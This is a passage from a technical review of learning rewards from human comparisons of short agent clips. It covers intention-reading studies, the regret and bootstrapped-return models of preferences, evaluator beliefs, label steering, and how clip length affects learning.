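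In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics Presented in Naturalistic Settings*, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) used a more everyday scene. They filmed four actors from across a table as each picked up a cup to drink from it or move it elsewhere. Hats hid the actors' eyes. The clips ended just before the cup left the table and lasted 1.1 seconds on average, similar in length to the clips in Christiano and colleagues' procedure.

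In the first experiment, 30 people had a median accuracy of 50.8%, and there was only weak evidence that they did better than chance. The researchers then published a plan for a larger experiment and ran it online. The 49 people in the analysis averaged 46.9%, which the paper counts as strong evidence that they could not do better than chance. They scored below chance by more than luck would easily explain (t(48) = −3.21). They may have relied on a cue that happened to be misleading in these 64 videos. If so, collecting more labels from similar people would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

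Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure the actors' movements, so they could not tell whether observers had missed the clues or there were none. They also discuss a 2013 experiment by Naish and colleagues, in which people moved differently depending on whether they were going to eat something or put it down, but observers did not notice the difference.

### Thin slices of behaviour

Research on first impressions is more encouraging about brief observation. Psychologists call a short excerpt of someone's behaviour, usually under five minutes, a thin slice. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results on how well people could predict social and clinical outcomes from such excerpts. The overall correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.39, which means the predictions accounted for about 15% of the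 variation in outcomes. Predictions based on less than half a minute of behaviour did not differ significantly in accuracy from those based on four or five minutes.

The analysis compared different studies, which may also have differed in what people were predicting, so it does not show that any five-minute video could be cut to half a minute without losing anything. Later research has found little difference between one minute and five for some judgments about people, but even one minute is much longer than a two-second clip.

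Some impressions from brief clips also support better predictions than others. In *Half a Minute* (1993), Ambady and Rosenthal asked strangers to rate teachers from very short clips and compared the ratings with evaluations from the teachers' own students. Teachers who looked optimistic or confident tended to get good evaluations, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. The correlations for looking honest (0.32) and looking free of anxiety (0.26) were not statistically significant. Because the study compared the ratings with teaching evaluations and not with a measure of honesty, it does not show that strangers misjudged the teachers' honesty.

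Thin slices probably work because a confident teacher tends to look confident for most of a lesson, so almost any half-minute is a fair sample. Evidence about a goal can be much more concentrated. In the earlier example of a wall with a single gap, all the evidence comes after the agent has passed through the gap.

### Reading robots and trained agents

In most of these experiments, observers judged people, or shapes that people had moved, so they could draw on their knowledge of human bodies and motives. That knowledge may not apply to a robot. Even people are sometimes hard to read. *Doing It Your Way* (2016) found that some individual styles of grasping revealed less about intention than others. *Observer-Agent Kinematic Similarity Facilitates Action Intention Decoding* (2020) found that people read intentions better when the other person moved as they did. A robot arm with unfamiliar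 joints would presumably be harder to read, and it might grasp a bottle the same way whatever it was going to do next.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested people's ability to identify the goals of trained agents. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. Energy pills temporarily turn the ghosts blue and let the player eat them. One agent earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and blue ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it was alive, so it did best by dying quickly.

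The researchers asked 100 people to pick the agent's goal from four options. People who saw a video of the agent playing from a similar situation were right 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was 35% when they instead saw a forecast of the agent's rewards, 29% with a description of its next action, and 23% with an image highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced that action.

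Even with video, people mistook the dot-eating agent for the one after pills and ghosts slightly more often than they identified it correctly (46 answers to 41). For the agent that was trying to die, people answered correctly 45 times, thought it was after pills and ghosts 28 times, and thought it was trying to survive 21 times. An agent that runs at a ghost to get killed can look like it is hunting, or like it is bad at staying alive. People's assumptions about its competence may therefore have affected which goal they inferred.

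People were also overconfident. They felt confident or very confident about 271 of their 400 answers to the video questions, but only 57% of those answers were right. More confident answers were somewhat more accurate for video, but with descriptions of the next action, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time. Towers and colleagues say that two earlier studies of trained agents also found that people performed poorly despite high confidence.

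The agents sometimes played badly, which may explain some of the mistakes. On the other hand, people had a list of four goals that always included the right one. Evaluators of a new agent may have no such list.

Without a list to choose from, people often describe agents in human terms. For *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people as they watched a character in a simple computer game learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. One inference was that the character wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", but the reward function did not include safety, and avoiding holes was only a way to reach the exit. Evaluators cannot tell from a clip of an agent steering around a hole whether safety is a goal or a means to one.

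The researchers thought the human-looking character, and their own questions about its "brain", might have encouraged such answers, so they used robots in a second study with 34 participants. One robot cleaned a room and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. Participants still attributed aims like safety and precision to the box-pushing robot, whose reward depended on how close the box was to its target and whether it got there. But the researchers had told participants the robots' objectives and rewards beforehand, so the study did not test whether people could work out an unknown goal.

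People judged the robots' progress fairly well from videos of three stages of training, which lasted about half a minute for the cleaning robot and a minute for the other. Their ratings of how much each robot had learned rose over time and broadly matched its actual performance. They correctly saw the cleaning robot as the faster learner early on and the other robot as the faster learner later. In the interviews, people who saw the learning process in separate clips made about three times as many statements as those who saw it in full, but the study did not measure whether the extra statements were accurate.

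### Immediate aims, later plans and conditions

People are best at recognising aims that affect movement continuously. A chaser keeps turning towards its target, and an agent going to a visible place gets closer with nearly every step. People can also notice wasted effort if they can see a shorter route, as Baker and colleagues' observers did when the dot did not use the gap. They may still misread an agent's effort if they do not know which movements are easy for its body.

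An agent's later plans are harder to infer. Observers guessed what would follow a grasp at close to chance, unless researchers had selected especially clear movements. Baker and colleagues' observers could work out that an agent had a stop to make on the way, but they saw complete runs.

The experiments did not test conditional aims, which an agent pursues only in certain circumstances. Guarding is the closest example, since what a guard does depends on the intruder. It was also the hardest of Barrett and colleagues' six interactions to recognise. Suppose a delivery van collects coins unless there is a sheep nearby. If 5% of clips include both a coin and a sheep, a random sample of 20 clips has a 36% chance of including none of them. An evaluator who does see the van pass a coin with a sheep nearby also needs to see it collect a coin with no sheep nearby to suspect that the sheep made the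 difference.

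## What a preference between two segments expresses

The learning algorithm receives only the evaluator's choice between two clips, not their view of what the agent is doing, so its designers have to make an assumption about what the evaluator compared. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the reward in each clip. Later researchers proposed that people also consider what the agent could have done instead, or what is likely to happen after the clip ends.

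### Three ways to score a segment

Suppose a segment starts in state s₀, ends in state s_T and earns the rewards r₀, r₁ and so on along the way. Its partial return is the sum of those rewards, and nothing outside the segment counts:

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}

Knox and colleagues proposed that people go by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones. If every action has a predictable result,

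regret = V*(s₀) − (partial return + V*(s_T))

Here V*(s) is the value of state s for an agent that acts optimally from then on. V*(s₀) is the most reward the agent could have earned from the start of the segment, and the bracket is the most it can earn in total given the moves it has made. Regret is zero if every move was optimal and positive otherwise, and people should prefer the segment with less regret.

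Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(s_T)

V has no asterisk because it is the evaluator's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. Any of the three scores can replace summed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, with a minus sign for regret.

To see how they differ, suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, where the run ends. From n steps away, its best possible total is −n. The table shows how an evaluator with correct estimates would score three two-step segments.

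| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal, from 5 steps away to 3 | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| Away from the goal, from 5 steps away to 7 | −2 | 4 | −9 |
| Toward the goal, from 9 steps away to 7 | −2 | 0 | −9 |

If people go by partial return, they have no preference between walking from 5 to 3 and walking from 5 to 7. Under both of the other accounts, the walk toward the goal scores 4 points higher, so the evaluator has a 98% chance of choosing it. Knox and colleagues illustrate a similar pair and suspect that most readers will also prefer the walk toward the goal.

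Regret and bootstrapped return can rank two segments differently when the segments start in different states. The agent that walks from 9 to 7 makes no mistakes, so its regret is as low as that of the agent that walks from 5 to 3. But its bootstrapped return is no better than that of the agent that walks the wrong way, because both end up 7 steps from the goal. An evaluator who uses bootstrapped return therefore gives an agent credit for a lucky starting position. If two segments start in the same state, V*(s₀) cancels out of the comparison, and both measures rank the segments identically as long as the evaluator's estimates are correct. Marklund and Van Roy mention that their score could include a term for the starting state, which would cover both cases.

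Knox and colleagues also give an example with a car. In one clip, it speeds toward a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape. The scrape reduces the reward, while the crash hasn't happened yet, so the first clip has the higher partial return even though it shows a car about to crash. Games like chess cause a similar problem, because if the only reward comes at the end, nearly every clip from the middle of a game has the same partial return.

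### Good decisions and good luck

When chance affects what happens, an agent can make a good decision and still get a bad result. The general formula for regret ignores luck by scoring each action by its expected consequences:

regret = sum over steps of [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

Q*(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 points or a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 points on average, so it is the better decision. A clip of the gamble has zero regret whether the agent wins or loses, and a clip of the safe option has a regret of 0.5. Ranked by partial return, the winning gamble comes first, the safe option second and the losing gamble last. An evaluator who judged only by regret would have no preference between the winning clip and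 the losing one, which seems hard to do. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that their training and the labelling interface influence which they judge.

A compromise, called the change in expected return, uses the simpler formula for regret with the sign reversed, even when chance is involved. Like regret, it accounts for where the segment starts and ends, but good luck raises the agent's score.

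### Labels from the delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on human labels from their delivery game. Participants learned the rules from instructions and practice games, which gave the rewards in dollars and described the aim as getting the best financial outcome for the van. They then drove the van twice on the study's 10 by 10 grid and compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

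The researchers measured how well each account predicted labels they had held back, using the same logarithmic penalty as in reward learning (lower is better). The average penalty was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. A model that gave every actual label a probability of 57% would average 0.57; the equivalent probability for partial return is 54%. Regret predicted better than partial return but still left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Some of this was unavoidable, because no model can beat guessing on a pair that someone labelled "same".

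A more direct test held the difference in partial return constant. When the two segments' partial returns differed by exactly 1 point, or by exactly 2, people still tended to choose the segment in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. People were therefore considering where the van started or ended up as well as the partial return.

The choice of account also affected what a program could learn from the labels. With large sets of labels, both accounts led to near-optimal driving, and with small sets regret did so more often. But partial return had help. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve its performance, and without them it led to worse driving than choosing moves at random. (Knox and colleagues also prove that labels based on partial return can leave the best policy undetermined, however many there are.)

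The main limitation is that the researchers had taught participants the reward function. The analysis required this, since nobody can calculate a segment's regret without knowing the rewards, but people who label clips of a backflipping robot are not given a reward function. The instruction to get the best financial outcome may also have encouraged participants to look ahead. On the other hand, the researchers designed the game so that bad driving would be easy to spot and the best route hard to work out from most positions, which should have made regret worse at predicting preferences. Because every move had a predictable result, the study could not show whether participants were judging the van's decisions or the outcomes.

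Other work shows signs of the same pattern. Marklund and Van Roy point out that in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the learned reward functions reflected rewards that people expected later. *SP3O* uses an account between partial return and regret, arguing that people may learn enough from watching the segments to extrapolate what comes next, without all the knowledge that regret assumes. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about unfinished pieces of reasoning. A reader may prefer one that has earned no reward so far because it seems promising, and would reverse that preference if they expected it to go wrong.

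People may also care about things that none of these scores measure. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots and could see each clip's total reward above it, as a guide for difficult cases. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower total, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy or indirect. The paper does not report how often this happened. Clumsiness could be a sign of poor decisions, in which case regret might explain the choice, but people could also just dislike how it looks.

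Regret has become popular enough that some researchers use it to generate artificial labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this for whole trajectories and cites Knox and colleagues' results as the reason. Such an experiment can test a learning algorithm, but it adds no evidence about how people choose.

### A false belief that looks like a goal

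Regret depends on V*, so an evaluator who compares segments by regret has to recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic when people lack expertise. Marklund and Van Roy add that one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions that people cannot make well themselves.

Their main example is a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Here is a version with numbers. The grid is a row of eight cells, with the treasure in cell 8 and the robot in cell 2. Each step costs 1 point. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to cell 1. In clip B, it takes two steps right, to cell 4.

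An evaluator who knows the grid expects the robot to need seven more steps after clip A and four more after clip B. The bootstrapped returns are −8 and −6 (leaving out the reward for the treasure, which is the same for both), so the evaluator should prefer B. Suppose instead that the evaluator mistakenly believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving cell 1 on the left reappears in cell 8. They then expect the robot to need only one more step after clip A. The returns become −2 and −6, so the evaluator should prefer A.

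Both evaluators want the same thing, but they give opposite labels. A program that assumes the labels are based on regret, and that the evaluator understands the grid, will misinterpret the second evaluator's preference for going left. Going left does not lead to the treasure, so the program infers that there is something valuable on the left, when the evaluator only has a false belief about the grid. Partial return does not help either, because it gives one step a smaller penalty than two and so favours clip A whatever the evaluator believes.

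A program that assumes bootstrapped return estimates r and V separately, so it can give cell 1 a high value without giving it any reward. It can separate the two because a reward in cell 1 would count whenever a segment passed through the cell, whereas the cell's value counts only if the segment ends there. Suppose the evaluator compares a robot that goes from cell 2 to cell 1 and back with one that goes from cell 2 to cell 3 and back. Each robot loses 2 points and ends in cell 2, so the evaluator's beliefs about the future don't affect the comparison. If the evaluator has no preference, cell 1 probably contains nothing they want. The designers can then discard the estimate of V and let the robot plan its own route using the reward function and a correct map.

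### What the separation of goals and beliefs requires

Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this works in general. It concerns a person's preferences between complete futures, which go on forever and may involve chance, and it rests on two axioms:

1. Reward representation. There is a reward function r such that the person prefers one future to another exactly when it has a higher expected total reward. (Infinite totals can be impossible to compare, so the formal version gives later rewards slightly less weight and then lets the difference in weight shrink to nothing.)
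2. Alignment. The person has some picture of how the agent will act and how the world will respond. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they would prefer the future that continues it according to that picture.

The theorem is that if both axioms hold, some combination of r and V reproduces all the person's preferences between segments. In any combination that does so, r also ranks complete futures as the person would. This holds even if the person's beliefs about the future are false.

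However, the evaluator's picture has to be the same for every clip, so the theorem does not cover an evaluator who starts to doubt an agent's abilities while watching it. Marklund and Van Roy suggest an extension in which people are uncertain about the world and learn from what they see. Their axioms also assume that the evaluator's reward depends on states the evaluator can observe, which is a strong assumption when the evidence is a short video from one camera.

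The alignment axiom also requires that, in the person's picture, how often the agent visits each state in the long run does not depend on where it starts, so whatever happens in a clip has only a temporary effect. This condition is needed because the reward function derived in the proof differs from the original by the average reward in the imagined future. If that average is the same from every starting point, every reward shifts by the same amount, which does not affect a comparison between two endless futures. A crash that wrecks the van for good could violate this condition. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding an imaginary state and action to the model can make the theorem apply to some preferences that would otherwise violate the axiom.

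They also ran a simulation on a 5 by 5 grid, with two artificial evaluators who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One knew the walls were solid. The other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on all the corners. From comparisons of short random segments, the program recovered the same reward function for both. It needed about 15,000 labels for each evaluator to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where the goal is worth 1 and the least rewarding cell 0.

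That is a lot of labels for 25 cells, and more than eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected. By design, the simulation excluded pairs of segments that ended in the same place, which made the problem harder. When all the segments ended in the same place, the value estimates cancelled and the program learned faster. It learned more slowly when the evaluators' expectations about the future were large compared with the rewards.

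The artificial evaluators chose by bootstrapped return because the researchers had programmed them to. Real people may choose differently, and the results depend on how. A program that assumes bootstrapped return can still learn from people who go by partial return, because it can set V to zero everywhere. But it cannot correct for the false beliefs of people who go by regret. Such people judge the decision itself, so an evaluator who believes in the wrap-around might approve when a robot in cell 1 pushes left against the wall and goes nowhere. The program would then attach a reward to pushing against the wall. Whether bootstrapped return separates goals from beliefs is therefore an empirical question that depends on how people choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a version of bootstrapped return with correct values to study the reverse problem, in which a program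 mistakes the value of a state for a reward.

### How capable the evaluator thinks the agent is

An evaluator who understands the environment perfectly can still be wrong about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which includes training on preference labels.) Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 points more than the inland road if the car stays on it, and 90 points less if the car goes over the edge. The cliff road is then the better choice only if the chance of an accident is below 10%. Regret is usually calculated on the assumption that the car will drive perfectly from then on, so the cliff road always has the lower regret.

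Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect driver with whatever driver the evaluator has in mind. In their account, the evaluator scores each action by comparing its expected result with the result the agent would normally get, assuming that the agent will behave afterwards as the evaluator imagines. They argue that the ideal evaluator would imagine whichever behaviour produces the labels that lead to the best agent after training, and that this is neither perfect behaviour nor the agent's current behaviour. Someone labelling clips is unlikely to know which behaviour that is.

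Under simplified conditions, they prove a limit on the damage from a wrong assumption. If the evaluator misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, which determines how much weight later rewards get. With γ = 0.99, a mistake of 1 point could cost up to 100 points. The proof assumes segments of a single step, labels without random errors and an agent that obeys all of them.

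They also trained agents on artificial labels in a grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff cells worth −200. Some agents moved at random a fixed proportion of the time, regardless of training. When the agent made no random moves, labels based on the assumption of perfect control led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for labels based on the assumption that it moved at random half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, labels based on that rate did better, with an average return of −7.36 compared with −8.45 for labels based on perfect control. Labels based on the agent's true rate of random moves gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The exception was an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better with labels based on perfect control (3.11) than with labels based on its true rate (1.47).

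To test whether such beliefs affect real labels, the researchers used clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of which showed legal driving. One clip in each pair showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car carried it out imperfectly, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

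People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe driving did (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crash is more likely to be the more cautious, by a margin of 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing.

This result has limitations. The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed only 138, after attention checks and balancing the groups at 46 each, and they used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Judging by people's written comments, the crash video lowered their opinion of the car as intended, but it may also have reminded them how much they dislike crashes. In that case, it would have changed what they wanted from any car, not just what they expected from this one.

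An evaluator's expectations about an agent presumably depend on its apparent goal as well as its skill. None of the three scores has a separate term for the agent's goal, because the rewards in all of them are the evaluator's. The apparent goal can still affect a label by changing what the evaluator expects to happen next. Suppose a clip from CoinRun ends as the agent runs toward a ledge with a coin on it. An evaluator who thinks the agent is trying to get the coin expects it to jump, while one who thinks it is trying to reach the end of the level expects it to run past. If both evaluators want the agent to get the coin, the first should give the clip a higher bootstrapped return, but the label does not show that they disagreed about the agent's goal.

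### Changing the labels without changing the clips

If people can judge clips in several ways, it may be possible to steer them toward the one that a learning algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They again taught everyone the rewards. Each experiment had a control group, a group steered toward partial return and a group steered toward regret.

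In the first experiment, the screen showed either the partial return or the regret of each segment, but the researchers did not tell people to use the numbers. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the scores, showed them how to choose by it and corrected them as they practised. (For regret, they taught the total the van could still reach, which gives the same ranking as regret when both segments start in the same place.) In a third experiment, people had the same lessons but then labelled segments from a different game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth and the rewards are different.

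The fourth experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The question for partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the one for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the choice of someone who always followed the given score. The figure before each arrow is for the control group, and the figure after it is for the group the researchers steered toward that score.

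| What the researchers changed | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught people to use the score | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught it in one game, tested it in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying or teaching a score had large effects, and the new wording raised agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points. Neither the wording nor lessons from another game increased agreement with regret. Agreement with regret had less room to rise, since the control groups in those experiments already matched it about 70% of the time. People who learned about regret before switching games also found it harder to concentrate than those who learned about partial return, and felt less able to work out the score. Hatgis-Kessell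 and colleagues suspect that this group was tired.

In all four experiments, the control group's labels matched regret better than partial return. This supports Knox and colleagues' earlier finding, although the game was very similar and some of the researchers were the same. People also seemed to find regret more natural. After the second experiment, those who had learned to use it rated how often they agreed with the preferences it implied at 6.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for partial return.

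A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge by the change in expected return. It had no significant effect of that kind, but it made their labels fit regret better. The question about decision-making, which was meant to encourage people to judge by regret, had no significant effect, so evidently even researchers who study the subject cannot always predict how a question will affect people's labels.

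The first experiment had around 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten. The statistical tests treated labels as the unit of analysis, so a few people with unusual habits could have had a large influence. The researchers excluded people who failed comprehension and attention checks, which removed 19 of 49 from the second experiment and 33 of 60 from the one on wording. The second experiment also changed the question along with the lessons. People who had learned about partial return were asked which path had the highest "score so far", so the effect in that row of the table is not due to teaching alone.

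In most of the experiments, each score best fitted the labels of the people whom the researchers had steered toward it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the displays and lessons therefore did more than help people understand the game's rewards, because better understanding should have improved the fit with both scores.

Teaching people to judge segments by partial return did not guarantee that a program would learn well from their labels. The labels matched partial return much better than the control group's did, but a program that learned from them, assuming they reflected partial return, drove poorly. The likely reason is that the labels covered too few pairs in which one segment ended the run early. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 artificial labels for such pairs.

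### Labels as answers to a survey

These results make it hard to treat a preference label as a fixed fact about what someone wants. In the wording experiment, groups that had learned the same rewards compared the same pairs of clips, but their labels depended on the question they were asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that such judgments are more like survey answers than observations of a stable preference. They also cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them.

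The labels are still not arbitrary. Without any steering, people's choices followed regret fairly well, and people were more willing to endorse regret than partial return. But a label is hard to interpret without a record of the question, the instructions and what the evaluator knew about the agent. Combining labels from "Which path do you prefer?" with labels from "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" mixes answers to two different questions.

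Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express preferences but not the underlying reward function. This is plausible in a game where the researchers have told everyone what a coin is worth, but less clear when someone has only a vague idea of what a good backflip looks like and may form an opinion partly in response to the question.

The question's influence on the labels could also be useful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting several sets of labels, each with its own question, and learning from all of them. In their lottery example, labels based on partial return would show that people prefer winning to losing, and labels based on regret would show that they think buying a ticket is a bad decision. A program trained only on the first set might learn to buy tickets.

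## How clip length changes the labels

An evaluator gives one answer per comparison, however long the clips are. A designer with a fixed amount of footage can therefore collect many labels on short clips or fewer labels on long ones.

Christiano and colleagues had to choose a clip length in 2017 and reported their experience briefly, without figures for each length. They found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. People took a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while for longer clips the rating time rose roughly in line with length. The team tried to pick the shortest length at which rating time was already rising this way, and settled on 1 to 2 seconds.

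Single frames did much worse than clips on the simulated robot tasks, and the team would have needed significantly more comparisons of single frames to match the results from clips. A program produced the labels in that test from the true reward, so human confusion can't explain the difference. A comparison of two single frames apparently gives the learning algorithm less information.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, can be confusing and hard to evaluate. The agent never learned to beat the first level with human labels, but with labels from a program it eventually performed almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Human confusion may have contributed to this difference, but there was only one training run with human labels, and inconsistency between contractors could also have played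 a part.

### Sampling error and forecasting error

Assmus and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why a middling length might be best. Their algorithm, SP3O, trains an agent directly from segment preferences without first fitting a reward function. They assume that an evaluator scores a clip by a form of bootstrapped return, in which the forecast starts at the clip's last step and supposes that the agent keeps behaving the same way. Suppose a program averages these scores to estimate how good the agent's policy is. With probability at least 1 − δ,

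error ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The symbols are:

- L is the number of steps in each clip.
- N is the total number of steps the evaluator watches before the program updates the policy.
- γ is the discount factor. A reward one step later counts γ times as much.
- ν is the most by which the evaluator's forecast can be wrong.
- δ is the chance that the error exceeds this limit.

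Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so a clip's score can't exceed 1 / (1 − γ).

The first term is sampling error. Each comparison uses two clips of L steps, so N steps provide N / (2L) comparisons, and longer clips give fewer of them. The second term is the evaluator's forecasting error, which counts in full with one-step clips because the whole score is a forecast. With longer clips the forecast starts later, so discounting reduces the error.

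If γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ν = 5, the highest possible score is 20, so the forecast can be wrong by a quarter of the full range.

| Clip length | Sampling error, N = 10,000 | Forecasting error | Total, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.12 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 3.15 | 4.37 | 3.54 |
| 43 | 2.52 | 0.58 | 3.10 | 1.38 |
| 71 | 3.24 | 0.14 | 3.37 | 1.16 |
| 150 | 4.70 | 0.00 | 4.71 | 1.49 |

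The total is lowest at 43 steps for N = 10,000 and at 71 steps for N = 100,000. A larger budget reduces sampling error, so the designer can use longer clips. With the smaller budget, any length from 30 to 60 steps keeps the total within 5% of its minimum, so the exact length isn't critical.

The best length depends much more on ν. For N = 10,000, it would be a single step if the forecast were never off by more than 1, and 76 steps if the forecast could be off by 20, the full range. Nobody seems to have measured ν for real evaluators.

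The agent's goal also enters the calculation here, because a person who misreads it will make a poor forecast. The formula uses the same ν for every clip length, but a longer clip may show the goal more clearly. If so, forecasts would improve as clips get longer, as well as mattering less, and the formula does not account for the improvement.

The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so the length that minimises it may not minimise the actual error. It also treats the evaluator's scores as known numbers. Real labels only show which of two clips is better, so SP3O has to estimate the difference in scores from how often evaluators choose each clip.

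### Tests with simulated evaluators

Assmus and colleagues tested the trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, in runs of 1,000 steps. They tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps, in increments of 5, and six viewing budgets, from one-sixteenth of their usual budget to twice as much. They averaged the results over 4,000 random seeds. The best length rose steadily with the budget, as the formula predicts.

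They also compared SP3O with three algorithms that learn from whole trajectories, using clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps and the same total viewing for SP3O as for two of the rivals. SP3O did relatively better as runs got longer. In all three simulated robots, at least one of its clip lengths beat every rival on the longest runs. (This comparison is slightly generous to SP3O, since it had three attempts at each task.)

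A program supplied all these labels. It used the rewards the agent actually collected after the clip ended as the evaluator's forecast. A human evaluator cannot see those rewards, so the experiments did not test human foresight. The experiments also needed far more labels than people could give. With 1,000-step runs and 5-step clips, the usual budget comes to 9,000 comparisons per policy update. The program answered each comparison 50 times, and training lasted 100 updates. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels for a whole task.

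In a text experiment from the same paper, the researchers used sentences as segments and trained a language model to write less toxic continuations of prompts. A toxicity classifier chose between sentences or between whole continuations. When continuations grew from 64 tokens (short pieces of text) to 128 and 256, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while the two algorithms that compared whole continuations reduced it more slowly. This suggests that segments are more useful when the full output is long. But a classifier can score toxicity one sentence at a time, which would not work for a quality like whether an argument is coherent.

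### Budgets of labels and budgets of steps

Studies of clip length can seem to disagree because they hold different things constant. SP3O's experiments fixed the total number of steps the evaluator watched. Knox and colleagues fixed the number of labels, so the evaluator watched more steps in total when the segments were longer.

They created 30 random variants of their delivery game and tried segments of 1 to 20 moves, with 3 to 3,000 artificial labels. When a program labelled segments by partial return and made no errors, longer segments clearly led to better driving, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between length and performance. With random errors in the labels, the correlation was 0.51 and the improvement was smaller. When the program labelled by regret, length had no significant effect without errors and only a slight one with them.

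That difference makes sense because regret already accounts for what lies beyond the segment. A longer segment helps partial return by including more of the consequences. With 20-move segments and no errors, the two accounts performed about equally well. Knox and colleagues also suspect a trade-off, since a label on a longer segment covers more moves but makes it harder to tell which ones deserve the credit.

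*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several evaluators with different priorities, also fixed the number of labels, at 300 comparisons per evaluator, and tested segments of 50, 35 and 1 steps. Longer segments improved performance, possibly because they gave the reward function more context, although the method still worked with shorter ones. Segment length affected performance more than a more sophisticated way of choosing which segments to compare.

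Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied evaluators who judge every part of a run. They divide each run of H steps into m segments of equal length, and the evaluator gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The more reward a segment contains, the likelier a thumbs up, according to the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers measure how much reward the agent loses while it is still learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. Their upper limit on this loss contains the factor

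exp(H × r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward (or penalty) for one step. With H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, the factor is about 72 billion if the evaluator judges the run as a whole, 148 with 5 segments and 3.5 with 20. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size in the worst case.

Longer clips can hide differences between agents because approval saturates. Suppose one agent earns 0.5 on every step and another earns 0.4. Over 100 steps they collect 50 and 40 points, and the evaluator is practically certain to give both a thumbs up, so the labels are identical. Over 5 steps they collect 2.5 and 2 points, and the chances of a thumbs up are 92% and 88%, a difference that enough labels will reveal.

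Du and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a small simulation with nine states and 30,000 runs, where the loss fell rapidly as the number of segments rose. But when the evaluator reported each segment's total reward, with some random error, segment length hardly mattered in theory or in simulation. More segments provide more reports, but each covers fewer steps, and these effects cancel out in estimates of a run's total reward.

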